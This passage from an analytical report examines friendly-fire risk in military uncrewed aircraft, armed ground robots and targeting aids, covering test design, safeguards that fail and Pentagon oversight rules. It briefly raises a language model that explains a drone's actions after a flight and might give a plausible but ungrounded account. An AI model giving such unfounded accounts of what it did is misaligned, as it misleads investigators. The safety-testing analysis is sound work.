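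The uncrewed aircraft Fury fired its first missile in July, and *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) reports that Vengeance fired its first in November. In Fury's test, Anduril's software took in a target track, an operator ordered the aircraft to engage it, and the aircraft fired. The target existed only as data, so the test could show that an order reaches the missile, but not whether the operator would have noticed if the track had belonged to a friendly force.

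The human's task is to choose the target and authorise the shot. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that only a human operator may decide to release a weapon. It also quotes a general who said the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Both statements can be true, but how much the pilot decides depends on the parameters. A pilot who permits attacks on any fighter inside a block of airspace, instead of judging a single contact and designating its track, has left the identification to the machine.

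In early October, an F-22 pilot controlled a Fury drone in flight for the first time, according to *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026). *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) describes the pilot as an airborne "quarterback" who gave the drone high-level directives.

*USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that two of each model flew from Nevada to Florida at the start of December for Emerald Flag, their first exercise with a large force of crewed aircraft. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, whose unit is preparing the drones for service, said beforehand that the lessons would cover trust as well as technical questions such as "Does the button I push to say 'target' work properly?" The Air Force wants at least 500 of these aircraft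 by 2032 and is buying them well before it knows how they behave in crowded airspace, where misidentification is most likely.

The behaviour of uncrewed aircraft will also change after delivery, because the Air Force buys the flying software separately. Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are competing to supply it, and the Air Force plans to pick one in the summer of 2027. Pilots may have to relearn how an uncrewed wingman behaves after each update, just as Maven's users may have to when it gets a new language model.

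Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon* reports that Bartlett's unit wants pilots to be able to question the software after a flight, using a language model that explains what the software did and why. This would be useful after a near miss if the explanation draws on recorded commands and sensor data, but a plausible explanation without that basis would mislead an investigator.

Other countries are at a similar stage. In December 2025 a Turkish Kizilelma fired a missile at a real target drone, and an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat hit one later that month. The Ghost Bat also joined a large exercise in the Pacific in 2026.

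### Ground robots at Fort Carson and after

The US Army's best-known trial of armed ground robots took place at Fort Carson, Colorado, in the summer of 2020. A platoon-sized group of soldiers controlled four robots from two modified Bradley fighting vehicles. The robots were stand-ins built from the M113, an old armoured personnel carrier (Roque, 2020). The soldiers practised reconnaissance and other cavalry tasks. Overt Defense's *US Army Robotic Combat Vehicle Live Fire Successful* (2020) describes a platoon live-fire exercise with two of the stand-ins.

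*U.S. Army GVSC and NGCV CFT conducting Robotic Combat Vehicle Soldier Operational* (Derryberry, 2020) describes an Army experiment to learn whether putting robots into ground units was feasible and would make those units more lethal. Ross Coffman, the general in charge, called the experiment "100% successful because we learned", though some of the technology was not ready for use. In the U.S. Army's *Robotic combat vehicles display next-gen features in live-fire exercises*, he said of sending robots into the worst places, "We're not there 100% yet." An outside party was to evaluate the crews and the robots.

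Learning is a fair measure of success for a first experiment, and this one was designed to collect soldiers' feedback, which can help identify problems such as a confusing control panel. Feedback alone cannot show whether a platoon with robots fires on friendly forces less often than one without. Testing that would require a second platoon doing the same tasks without robots, and friendly vehicles placed among the targets.

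Larger trials followed. At Fort Benning, Georgia, an infantry company spent a month with four lighter robots. The U.S. Army's *‘Game Changer’ for RCVs at Fort Benning* reports that people were calling them "game changing". According to Soldier Systems Daily, the Army planned to use three platoons of robots with their control vehicles in the next phase, at Fort Hood, Texas. The U.S. Army's *1-7 Cav support Army senior leaders with robotic vehicles' decision-making* says this phase would gather quantitative data as well as opinions, to help the Army decide what to buy. The Army halted the Robotic Combat Vehicle programme in 2025, during a wider cut to its vehicle plans. In Ukraine, both armies use small remote-controlled vehicles, mostly to carry supplies and bring back the wounded.

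Armed ground robots have still left much of the work to people. In a simulation described in the U.S. Army's *Research suggests Soldiers, AI are trusting one another* (2020), it took three people to run one armed vehicle. One West Point cadet handled its movement, another operated the weapon, and an Army researcher acted as commander. The researchers scored crews on how quickly and precisely they destroyed enemy targets. As with the aids tested earlier, such a score doesn't measure whether a crew would hold fire on a friend.

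### When a robot harms its own side

The simplest way for an uncrewed vehicle to kill people on its own side is to collide with them, though this counts as an accident and not as friendly fire. In April 2026 a Vengeance prototype crashed shortly after take-off, with nobody else in its path. General Atomics resumed test flights about six weeks later with a software fix. Trevithick and Altman also link to a report in which US Marines say that keeping uncrewed wingmen from hitting the crewed aircraft beside them is still a challenge.

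A robot's estimate of its own position can also be wrong. Suppose a scout robot's navigation system places it 200 metres north of its true position. The scout locates each contact by adding the measured distance and direction to its own position, so it reports every contact 200 metres too far north. Enemy vehicles may then appear on top of a friendly platoon, or the platoon may appear where the enemy is. The error is hard to spot because the contacts are still spaced correctly.

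If a scout robot's compass is wrong by three degrees, a contact 2,000 metres away will appear about 105 metres to one side of its true position, and this offset grows with distance. Artillery firing at the reported coordinates would miss, but a gunner aiming through the robot's own camera would still hit what is in the picture.

Outdated orders can also cause friendly fire. Suppose an officer permits an armed robot to fire at any vehicle on a bridge, and five minutes later the communications link fails, so the officer can't cancel the order. Ten minutes after that, friendly troops capture the bridge and drive across. A human crew with the same order might notice that the shooting had stopped, or recognise the vehicles. The robot would need software that can do the same, or a rule that cancels the order automatically.

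#### Getting close enough to look

A robot can also prevent friendly fire, because it can approach a contact without risking a crew. A camera puts six times as many pixels across a vehicle from 500 metres as from 3,000 metres, which may be enough to show a marking or a fuel tank that changes the vehicle's outline. A robot can get very close while its operator stays somewhere quiet, whereas tanks at the National Training Center did so only in desperate fighting.

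An armed robot can also wait for stronger evidence before it fires. Under the earlier rule for when to fire, a tank crew that considers hitting a friend and missing a hostile equally bad should fire only if the probability that the contact is hostile is above 0.5. If a missed hostile would destroy only an empty robot, and hitting a friend would be ten times as bad, the threshold rises to 0.91. A robot defending only itself should therefore hold fire in some cases where a tank crew would reasonably shoot.

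The advantage disappears if the robot is protecting people, because a missed hostile may kill them. The operator also sees the contact through a camera and a radio link. If the video arrives half a second late, a vehicle crossing at 40 kilometres an hour is more than five metres from where it appears. A robot that has gone forward to look is in front of friendly guns, where gunners expect to see the enemy.

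### When forces shoot at their own robot

In late February 2024 the German frigate Hessen, newly arrived in the Red Sea, fired two missiles at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone. Both missed, and the drone continued its mission. A US official gave the date as 27 February, while TWZ's *German Frigate Mistakenly Fires On MQ-9, Downs Two Houthi Drones* dates the shots to the evening before. The drone was flying with its transponder off, according to the German report cited by Sprenger (2024), and the ship fired after asking nearby allies about it.

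The German navy's chief, Vice Admiral Jan Christian Kaack, called the engagement "textbook". According to DW's *Red Sea crisis*, officials said the crew detected the object, received no IFF signal, and asked allies whether it was theirs. When they got "no or a negative response", they judged it hostile.

That procedure is unreliable when allies don't answer. A denial from an ally who would know is good evidence that a drone is hostile, but no answer is very weak evidence, because the ally may not have heard the question or may not know. TWZ reports that the crew's efforts to clarify the drone's identity with US forces were unsuccessful, which sounds more like no answer than a denial. In that case, the crew was missing two replies, one from the transponder and one from the allies. If the Americans were flying the drone discreetly, that could have explained both, and the second missing reply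 should have added little to the evidence that the drone was hostile.

The Hessen was on a European Union mission, which The Maritime Executive's *German Navy Tried to Shoot Down an American Drone* describes as outside the command and communications structure of Prosperity Guardian, the American-led operation in the same waters. A US official told Air & Space Forces Magazine's *German Navy Mistakenly Fires Missiles at USAF MQ-9 Over Red Sea* that the drone was flying for Prosperity Guardian, but the German magazine Spiegel, cited by TWZ, reported that it belonged to a separate counter-terrorism operation. If the official is right, a list of flights shared between the two naval missions could have identified the drone. If Spiegel is right, the list would also have had to include an operation that might not want to disclose its flights.

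A better classifier might have identified the aircraft as a Reaper, but not necessarily whose it was. Switching on the transponder would have been easier. Spiegel also reported that both missiles failed for technical reasons, so no safeguard saved the drone.

Nobody would have died if the missiles had hit, so casualty statistics would not have included the incident. A crew that is sure a contact has nobody aboard also has more reason to fire, because hitting a friend would destroy a machine, while failing to stop a hostile could kill sailors. If failing to stop a hostile is ten times as bad as hitting a friend, the threshold for firing is a 0.09 probability that the contact is hostile, and a crew can reasonably shoot at drones that are probably friendly. Commanders may accept some losses of this kind. But a contact the crew takes for a drone may have a pilot in it, as the two jets near Gettysburg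 did.

### When an enemy drone arrives among friendly ones

The opposite mistake is to take an enemy drone for one's own. The usual example is the attack on Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, on 28 January 2024. A militia's drone hit the living quarters, killed three soldiers and wounded more than 70. The next day, two unnamed officials said the base might have confused the drone with an American one returning at the same time (Baldor and Madhani, 2024, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*).

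The Army's investigation reached a different conclusion. Stars and Stripes (2025) published a detailed account based on the report, more than half of which the Army withheld. About 90 minutes before the attack, the base received a warning that militias on social media were discussing a drone strike. At 5:30 a.m., the watch team was following an American drone as it finished a flight. A minute later, the radar screen showed an unknown object coming from the south. The team kept tracking the friendly drone with its powerful surveillance camera. The explosion came at 5:35.

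Investigators blamed a "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft". Soldiers on watch said that they hadn't seen the enemy drone on their screens, and described two objects that they took for birds or thought too far away to matter. So nobody appears to have mistaken the drone for a friendly one. In the terms used earlier, the attack was a missed hostile, but the failure came at detection, before anyone tried to identify the contact.

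A classifier that waited for someone to select a contact would therefore have been useless, because the team needed something to pull its attention away from the landing. Software could match the friendly drone's reported position to one mark on the radar and sound an alarm for any others. Birds would be the main difficulty, since the radars at Tower 22 could not classify objects as drones, and a tired crew will learn to ignore an alarm that sounds for every flock.

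If the crew had identified the drone correctly, four minutes would have been enough time to order everyone to take cover. The base could not have shot it down, because its only defences against drones were electronic jammers. An enlisted leader was in charge of the night shift, and investigators found that the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions". The crew was also worn out by 12-hour shifts, which the Army later cut to eight hours.

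The report puts much of the blame on the watch team and the base's leaders, which seems a little harsh. Four months earlier, Army Central, the headquarters responsible for the region, had refused the base a system that could shoot down drones. The report says a request for a better radar was also refused.

The militants may have timed the attack for the landing, when the base was least able to detect it. Any force that flies drones on a schedule gives an enemy the same opportunity. The force can vary the schedule and have one person watch the landing while another watches everything else.

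### How many robots one person can handle

The watch team lost track of the sky because of one friendly drone. An operator responsible for several robots faces the same problem continuously. How many one person can handle depends on how long each robot needs attention and how long it can then be left alone:

maximum number of robots = (time alone + attention time) / attention time

Suppose each robot needs 20 seconds of attention and can then manage by itself for 60. One operator can serve four robots, because attending to all four takes 80 seconds, and the first robot then needs attention again. The table uses invented times to show how this limit changes.

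| Situation | Attention each time | Time alone | Most robots per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet route | 20 seconds | 60 seconds | 4 |
| Quiet route, plus 10 seconds to recall what each robot was doing | 30 seconds | 60 seconds | 3 |
| Robots in contact with possible enemies | 30 seconds | 15 seconds | 1 |
| Quiet route, more capable software | 20 seconds | 300 seconds | 16 |

An operator who can handle four robots on a quiet road can handle only one when every robot has found a possible enemy. A unit staffed for the quiet road will therefore be short of people when somebody has to tell friend from foe.

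The limits are also optimistic, because they assume the robots take turns. If each of four robots needs the operator's attention a quarter of the time, at random moments, two or more will need it at once about 26 per cent of the time. With two robots, the figure is 6 per cent. A robot left waiting may be aiming at a friendly patrol.

More capable software lets one operator supervise more robots, but the operator then knows less about each one. With 16 robots, the operator returns to each one every 320 seconds, in which time a patrol on foot can walk about 450 metres. The operator then has to judge a contact with little memory of what was there before, and the quickest option is to accept the robot's label.

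The Air Force's director of force design believes that one fighter can control more drones than the service used to think, and with less sophisticated software, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. Trevithick and Altman cite an Air Force general's warning that pilots could be overwhelmed by data when they control these aircraft. Both may be right, because a pilot can probably send six drones to patrol six areas but probably can't check six contacts while flying a fighter. The F-16 simulator study is a poor guide to a busy fight because each mission had only five contacts.

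A useful measure of an operator's capacity would include both the number of robots and how many contacts the operator can check properly per minute. Software can help by queuing requests in order of urgency and by making robots hold their fire while they wait for a decision. Holding fire also carries a risk, because a waiting robot may be destroyed or let an attacker past.

### Safeguards and how each can fail

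#### Exclusion areas

An exclusion area is a zone on a robot's map that the robot may not enter or fire into, such as a village or the ground around a friendly company. It is one of the better safeguards because it works without a radio link or an operator's attention.

The robot checks the area where it must not fire against its own estimate of where it is. If that estimate is 200 metres out, so is the boundary. Without satellite navigation, the uncertainty grows as the robot travels, so the margin around the area has to grow too. If the position error is 2 per cent of the distance covered, the robot will be 60 metres out after three kilometres. The friendly company inside the area may also have moved since somebody drew it. For a gun, the software has to check the whole line of fire, because a bullet that misses a target outside the area can carry on into it.

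#### Timed permission

Timed permission lets a robot fire only for a set period, after which a person has to renew the order. This deals with the captured bridge if the period is short enough. A commander can calculate the period from the position and speed of the nearest friendly unit. If that unit is two kilometres from the target, can move at 40 kilometres an hour, and would be in danger within 500 metres of the target, it needs 135 seconds to travel the 1,500 metres to the edge of the danger area. Permission should expire before then, early enough to allow for a missile's flight time.

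The calculation fails if untracked friendly troops are closer than the tracked ones. It can also fail because renewing permission is tedious. An operator who has to renew permission for four robots every two minutes will do so every 30 seconds on average, and will soon either press the button without looking or ask for a longer period.

#### Behaviour on loss of link

Designers have to decide in advance what a robot does when it can't hear its operator, and every choice can hurt someone.

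| What the robot does | How it protects friends | How it can harm them or be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Stops, or circles in one place | Friends can predict where it will be | It may block a road under fire, or run out of fuel |
| Returns to base | It leaves the area where troops are fighting | It approaches its own air defences unannounced, as an attacker would |
| Carries on with its weapons locked | It follows a route that friends may already know | Friends may have moved into its path |
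| Carries on with its weapons available | It can still defend the unit it accompanies | It acts on an old order |

Returning to base is a natural choice for an aircraft that loses its control link, but it recreates the conditions in which Gettysburg and the Patriot battery fired on friendly jets. The return is safer if the aircraft follows a route and height that every battery knows in advance, and if its IFF transponder uses separate equipment from the failed link. Locking the weapons is the best default for most armed robots. The exception is a robot that defends people against missiles or drones, because a few seconds without firing could be fatal and an enemy could disarm the robot by jamming its link.

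The robot also has to detect that it has lost the link. If the time threshold is too short, it will start returning home every time it passes behind a hill.

#### Position reporting

A robot that reports its position appears on friendly maps, which should keep gunners from shooting at it. The reports help only people on the same network, and the Hessen belonged to a different mission. An enemy may also detect the transmissions, so crews have a reason to switch them off. If the reports and commands share a link and that link fails, the robot disappears from the map just as it starts doing something its operator did not order.

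#### Physical separation

Keeping robots and people apart protects people even when the software is wrong. Planners can give drones their own altitudes or flying times, and engineers can fit a metal stop that prevents a gun from turning towards the vehicles behind it. But an uncrewed wingman has to fly fairly near its fighter to be useful, and a robot that guards infantry has to be among them. Aircraft can also lose their separation quickly, since two flying towards each other at 250 metres a second each will close a three-kilometre gap in six seconds.

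#### Safeguards that fail together

Commanders can combine these measures, but the combination may protect less than expected if the measures share a weakness. If two safeguards fail independently, each once in 100 missions, both fail together once in 10,000. If both rely on the same satellite receiver, one jammer can defeat them together, and the rate of joint failure may be close to once in 100. Exclusion areas, position reports and separation by height or route can all depend on that receiver. A buyer should ask which safeguards still work when satellite navigation is jammed and the link is down, since an enemy will try to cause both at once. The metal stop on the gun will still work, as will a timer that runs on the robot's own clock.

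## Testing the operator and the machine together

A manufacturer can quickly measure a classifier's error rate on stored images. That rate doesn't predict how often a crew using the classifier will fire on friendly forces, because the crew will catch some of the wrong labels and make mistakes of its own.

In an invented example, an unaided crew would fire at 15 of 1,000 friendly contacts. Classifier A labels 50 of them hostile, but most are aircraft in plain view, and the crew overrules it on 40 and fires at the other 10. Classifier B labels only 20 hostile, but these are distant or half-hidden contacts that the crew can't recognise either, so it overrules the classifier on two and fires at the other 18. With either classifier, the crew also fires at two correctly labelled friends, which brings the total to 12 with A and 20 with B.

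| | Friends labelled hostile | Wrong labels the crew follows | Other friends fired at | Total friends fired at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | – | – | 15 | 15 |
| Classifier A | 50 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Classifier B | 20 | 18 | 2 | 20 |

Classifier B would easily get the best score in a test of the software alone, but a crew would do better with no aid than with Classifier B. Only a trial with people can show this.

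### A test plan in order

Testers should first write down the decision that the aid supports. An example is whether a cruiser's watch team, with three minutes to decide under the fleet's current rules of engagement, should fire at an unidentified contact closing on the carrier. A goal such as "improving situation awareness" is too vague, because almost any result could count as a success.

The next step is to choose comparison crews who will work without the aid. They should have everything they would have at sea today, including IFF and a radio link to the carrier. They also need as many hours of practice as the crews learning the aid, or the trial may only measure the effect of extra training. If a cheaper remedy exists, such as a list of friendly aircraft still in the air, another group should try it.

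Testers then choose the measures before anyone sees a result. The main ones are the shares of friends fired at, neutrals fired at and enemies missed, each reported separately. Sensitivity (d′) and bias (c) can be calculated from the results for friends and enemies. The time taken for each decision and how often the crew asked somebody else are also worth recording. The testers should state in advance how many extra missed hostiles they would accept for a given fall in false hostiles. Otherwise, someone who wants to buy the aid can wait for the results and emphasise whichever figure makes it look better.

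The contacts should resemble those the crew will meet, including airliners, allies without compatible IFF and damaged jets that have left their flight plan. A realistic mix has few hostiles, which makes it hard to measure how often the crew misses them. If nine contacts in ten are friendly, a trial with 430 friendly contacts has only about 48 hostiles. A crew that hits 80 per cent of those could have a true hit rate from about 69 to 91 per cent. Adding hostiles would narrow the range but also make the crew readier to fire, so a longer trial is better.

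Once the crews can use the aid in good conditions, the testers add faults. They can delay the map, drop IFF replies, or make the classifier misidentify contacts. These should be contacts that people also find difficult, because random errors are too easy to catch. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) points out that in war a team leader may die or a subordinate may lose contact with the team, so testers should remove the officer who normally decides from some runs.

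Faults can also combine. Testing every combination of six faults, each on or off, would take 64 runs, but six well-chosen runs are enough to try every pair of faults in all four on-off arrangements. These runs may expose a dangerous pair, though they can't show how often it would cause a mistake.

Finally, the testers repeat the trial with the crews who will use the aid, on their own equipment and at the end of a long watch, because results from volunteers may not apply to them.

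### How many trials it takes

A trial with no errors doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, known as the 95 per cent upper bound:

p ≈ 3 / n

To show that a crew fires at fewer than one friend in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 friendly contacts without a mistake. If the crew makes one mistake, they need about 4,740 contacts in total.

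Comparing two error rates usually takes more. If the rate is p₁ without the aid and p₂ with it, each group needs about this many friendly contacts:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance (its power) of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when there is none. In each row below, the aid halves the error rate.

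| Friends fired at without the aid | With the aid | Friendly contacts needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | about 200 |
| 10% | 5% | about 430 |
| 1% | 0.5% | about 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | about 47,000 |

At five minutes per contact, the trial in the third row would take nearly 800 hours for the friendly contacts alone. Kogler got clear results from 60 friendly targets in each condition only because errors were very common without an aid and disappeared with a perfect aid.

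Testers can make contacts harder to identify so that errors are more frequent. This is a sensible way to find out whether the aid helps with difficult contacts, but the error rates from such a test won't apply to ordinary ones.

#### Why one crew can't do all the trials

These formulas assume independent trials. Contacts judged by the same crew aren't independent, because a crew that misunderstands a symbol will misunderstand it every time. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by the "design effect":

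design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of contacts per crew, and ρ, which usually lies between 0 and 1, measures how much more alike results from the same crew are than results from different crews. Suppose ten crews judge 43 friendly contacts each, and ρ is only 0.05. The design effect is then 3.1, so the 430 contacts give about as much information as 140 independent ones.

Giving each crew more contacts soon adds little information. With ρ at 0.05, one crew's contacts can never provide more information than 20 independent contacts, however many the crew handles, so each group would need at least 22 crews to reach the equivalent of 430 independent contacts.

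A test is more efficient if every crew works both with and without the aid, because differences in skill between crews then largely cancel out. Half the crews should start with the aid so that practice doesn't favour either condition. The test still needs a fair number of crews, because some will trust the aid far more than others.

Test records with no errors have the same limitation. If none of ten crews makes a particular mistake in testing, as many as a quarter of all crews might still make it. Similarly, 3,000 frames of one tank crossing a field in an afternoon are closer to one trial than to 3,000, because the frames are so alike.

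### Simulation, live exercises and operational records

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends combining live, virtual and constructive testing. In a live test, real people use real equipment. In a virtual test, real people operate simulated equipment, and in a constructive test, a computer simulates both the people and the equipment. Testers start with mostly constructive elements and add live and virtual ones as the system matures.

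Simulation is the only practical way to test with thousands of contacts, and it lets testers repeat a dangerous situation exactly. Software can also vary the weather and sensor noise automatically and search for conditions in which a classifier's output changes abruptly, so that testers can focus their limited live testing there. But if simulated radar returns lack the features that cause errors with real radar, the aid will look better than it is.

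Live exercises involve real radios, bad weather and tired people, but far fewer contacts, and nobody's life depends on the decision. They are especially good at exposing faults in the connections between systems, such as the mismatched message standards that testers found with Mode 5 IFF in 2013. Allies need to take part, because a national trial can't show whether one army's equipment responds to another's. NATO members and partners brought several identification devices together for this purpose in 2005, at the Urgent Quest exercise on Salisbury Plain in England.

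Operational records show how crews perform in real danger and with the real mix of contacts. But they seldom include a comparable crew without the aid, and a contact's true identity may never be known. Friendly-fire deaths are also too rare to show whether a new aid has worked.

#### Near misses and what to divide them by

Near misses, in which a crew targets a friend but doesn't hit it, are more common than deaths, so a change shows up sooner. Suppose near misses fall from 40 one year to 20 the next, with the same number of friendly contacts. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 1 per cent of the time. A fall from two deaths to one would be almost no evidence of a real change.

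The count depends on accurate reporting. The Navy's first announcement about Gettysburg left out the near miss, and sailors who expect punishment will report less. American civil aviation reduces this problem by having NASA, which doesn't discipline pilots, collect confidential safety reports. A force could do something similar, and its weapons software could automatically log every targeted track that later proves friendly.

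A useful report records what the display showed, what the crew believed and which safeguard, if any, stopped the shot.

Near misses should also be reported as a percentage of the friendly aircraft that passed the ship. If two ships each report three near misses in a month, but 600 friendly aircraft passed one and 60 passed the other, their rates are 0.5 and 5 per cent. Crews therefore have to record the contacts they left alone, which is easy to neglect because nothing happened. Reports should also give the number of engagements, because a faster aid may lead crews to engage more often.

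### Different tests for robots and software

A robot can injure someone even when nobody has followed bad advice, so its testers begin with movement. If a ground robot travelling at 40 kilometres an hour takes half a second to react to a stop command and then slows by four metres per second every second, it will travel about 21 metres before it stops. On wet grass, with half the braking, it will travel about 36 metres. Testers should measure this distance on every surface the robot will use, and send the stop command while it is turning, aiming and receiving a weak signal.

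Testers should also cut the control link at risky moments, such as when the robot is pointing its gun or crossing friendly lines. They should check that the weapon locks and time how long the robot takes to detect the loss. Jamming the robot's satellite navigation shows how far its estimated position drifts, and so how wide the margin around a no-fire area has to be.

Much of this testing can begin on a stand-in for the final vehicle. The Department of Defense guidebook describes testing software on simulated aircraft, then small drones, then a modified fighter, before it goes into the real aircraft. A stand-in can test the software's choices but not how the final vehicle brakes or turns. The guidebook also covers formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a design meets its specification. Engineers could prove that a robot will never fire when its calculated line of fire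 enters a no-fire area, but the robot could still fire into that area if it miscalculated its position.

To test software in a command post, testers need to change the data it receives. They can switch off a source, or send the same report by two routes and see whether the software treats them as two sightings. To test for shared errors, they can mark a friendly unit as an enemy during an exercise and count how many headquarters act on the symbol before someone corrects it.

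Testers need to watch users for weeks, because automation bias takes time to develop. Airports test security staff, who face a similar problem, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of harmless bags. A headquarters could plant strike proposals that would endanger friendly troops, provided the software can't send the resulting order. In the earlier example, an officer met a dangerous proposal about every 12 days. Planting two a week would give 26 in three months, enough to show whether the officer was still catching most of them.

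### The Pentagon's rules and Britain's

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how the American armed forces must test AI-enabled and autonomous systems in realistic conditions. Testers must evaluate each AI model inside the complete system and with its human users. The measures include accuracy, response time, workload, and whether users can predict what the system will do and react when it behaves unexpectedly.

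The manual separates training data from test data. Developers and testers share one test set to evaluate the model consistently. The testers also keep an independent set that the developers never see, which must contain both familiar and unfamiliar examples. This makes it harder for a supplier to tune a classifier to the test.

These are good requirements, although the manual leaves the number of trials and the pass mark to each programme's test plan. It also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until suitable test procedures mature, so it doesn't cover the language models inside Maven. The guidebook on autonomous systems doesn't cover them either, because it excludes decision aids that don't physically act. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025)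 deals with AI-enabled systems during development, before the operational tests that the manual governs.

Britain's Ministry of Defence issued its own directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. It likewise treats testing as work that continues throughout a system's life.

### Testing again after a change

An update can raise a classifier's average accuracy and still make it more dangerous. Suppose testers run 10,000 stored contacts through the old and new versions, and the new one corrects 70 errors but makes 50 new ones. Accuracy has risen by 0.2 percentage points, but if most of the new errors involve one ally's helicopters, that ally is now at greater risk.

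Replaying stored contacts takes little enough effort to do for every update. A new trial with crews is worthwhile when an update changes the display, the recommendations or the kinds of mistake the software makes.

Moving to a new theatre requires more testing, because the stored contacts come from the old one. Testers need local examples of friendly, enemy and civilian contacts. They also need a new estimate of how common each type is, because that affects how often a "hostile" label is right.

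The Department of Defense manual requires each programme manager to decide in advance what will trigger new tests after fielding. Testers must also support timely detection of data drift (a gradual change in the information reaching the model) and ways to disengage a faulty system or return to an earlier version. Returning to an earlier version works best if crews have practised with it recently.

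### Who is left to do the testing

The Pentagon office that issued the manual, DOT&E, now has far fewer people to oversee the tests. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut functions that were redundant or not required by law, and estimated this would save $300 million a year. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office went from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30.

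The number has since risen. The tables in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 45 authorised posts in January 2026. The team that assesses cyber security has nine of its former ten posts, but air warfare and land warfare, which matter a great deal for friendly fire, have six of 14 and five of 19.

The office also oversees fewer programmes, 173 in 2025 compared with 265 the year before. Even so, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about two before the cuts to nearly six just after them. With 45 posts and the same 173 programmes, it would be about four. Staff told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped.

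The armed services still run their own operational tests, but these cuts leave fewer independent people to notice that, say, a trial with 60 contacts can't support a programme's claim. GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes, and delaying an aid leaves people without its protection in the meantime. But Gettysburg's crew already had plenty of equipment and needed someone to find out that it didn't work reliably together.

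DOT&E oversaw only 15 of about 110 fast-track programmes in February 2026, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) that cites GAO. Staff fear that the services could use the fast-track route to avoid some tests. In December 2025 GAO had recommended that the Pentagon involve testers earlier, test repeatedly during development and keep asking users for their views. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations but, according to the letter, had carried out none by August.

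Outsiders can also see less of the test results. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reports that DOT&E removed all its public reports from its website. The findings about Mode 5 in 2013 came from a public report of this kind.

The Pentagon office that oversees responsible AI use is also short of staff. It had filled three of its ten posts by February, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, counts 378 reported uses of AI across the department. GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each, and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the output.

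The Pentagon hopes to use AI for more of this testing. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) describes Ender's Foundry, a project meant to speed up simulation and testing. It could make trials with thousands of contacts affordable, but someone independent would still have to check that the simulated crews make the same mistakes as real ones.

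## Deciding who must oversee robots and software, and how

Suppose a country's armed forces buy four systems: software that labels contacts for a ship's crew, a planning tool that ranks targets for a headquarters, an unarmed scout robot, and the same robot with a machine gun. Somebody has to decide whether each one may enter service, who supervises its use, and who is accountable if it contributes to the death of a friendly soldier.

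Existing rules understandably concentrate on the armed robot, since it is the only one of the four that can shoot anyone. But people decided to fire on the Black Hawks, the Tornado and the jets near Gettysburg, so rules that covered only machines that choose their own targets would not have applied in any of the three cases.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It distinguishes autonomous weapons, which select their own targets, from semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon's software may still find, identify and rank contacts and time the shot.

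A specific group means something like one flight of enemy aircraft. A type of aircraft is too general to count. So the same Fury with the same missile is a semi-autonomous weapon when a pilot orders it to attack a particular pair of jets, and an autonomous one when the pilot lets it attack any fighter of a certain type inside a block of airspace.

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That could mean a decision about each shot, or a decision hours earlier about where the weapon may fire. People often mistakenly believe that the directive requires a person to approve every attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office "simply wrong" for saying so in 2021.

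#### Who approves what

Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon will finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, and that it will stop or consult the operator if it can't. If the algorithms, targets or surroundings later change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them, the weapon must be approved again. An autonomous wingman could therefore need another review if it gets new flying software.

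Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this approval. Nor do weapons that defend a crewed ship or an occupied base against attacks that are too fast or too numerous, as long as an operator supervises them and their intended targets are objects, not people. A Patriot battery set to fire automatically at missiles would probably qualify. The exemption makes sense because these attacks leave the least time to wait for a human. But it depends on the weapon's intended target, and the Tornado's crew died because Patriot misclassified their aircraft as a missile.

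Weapons exempt from the senior review still need testing and legal review, and Pentagon purchasing rules must require a written record of why each one is exempt. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in urgent cases.

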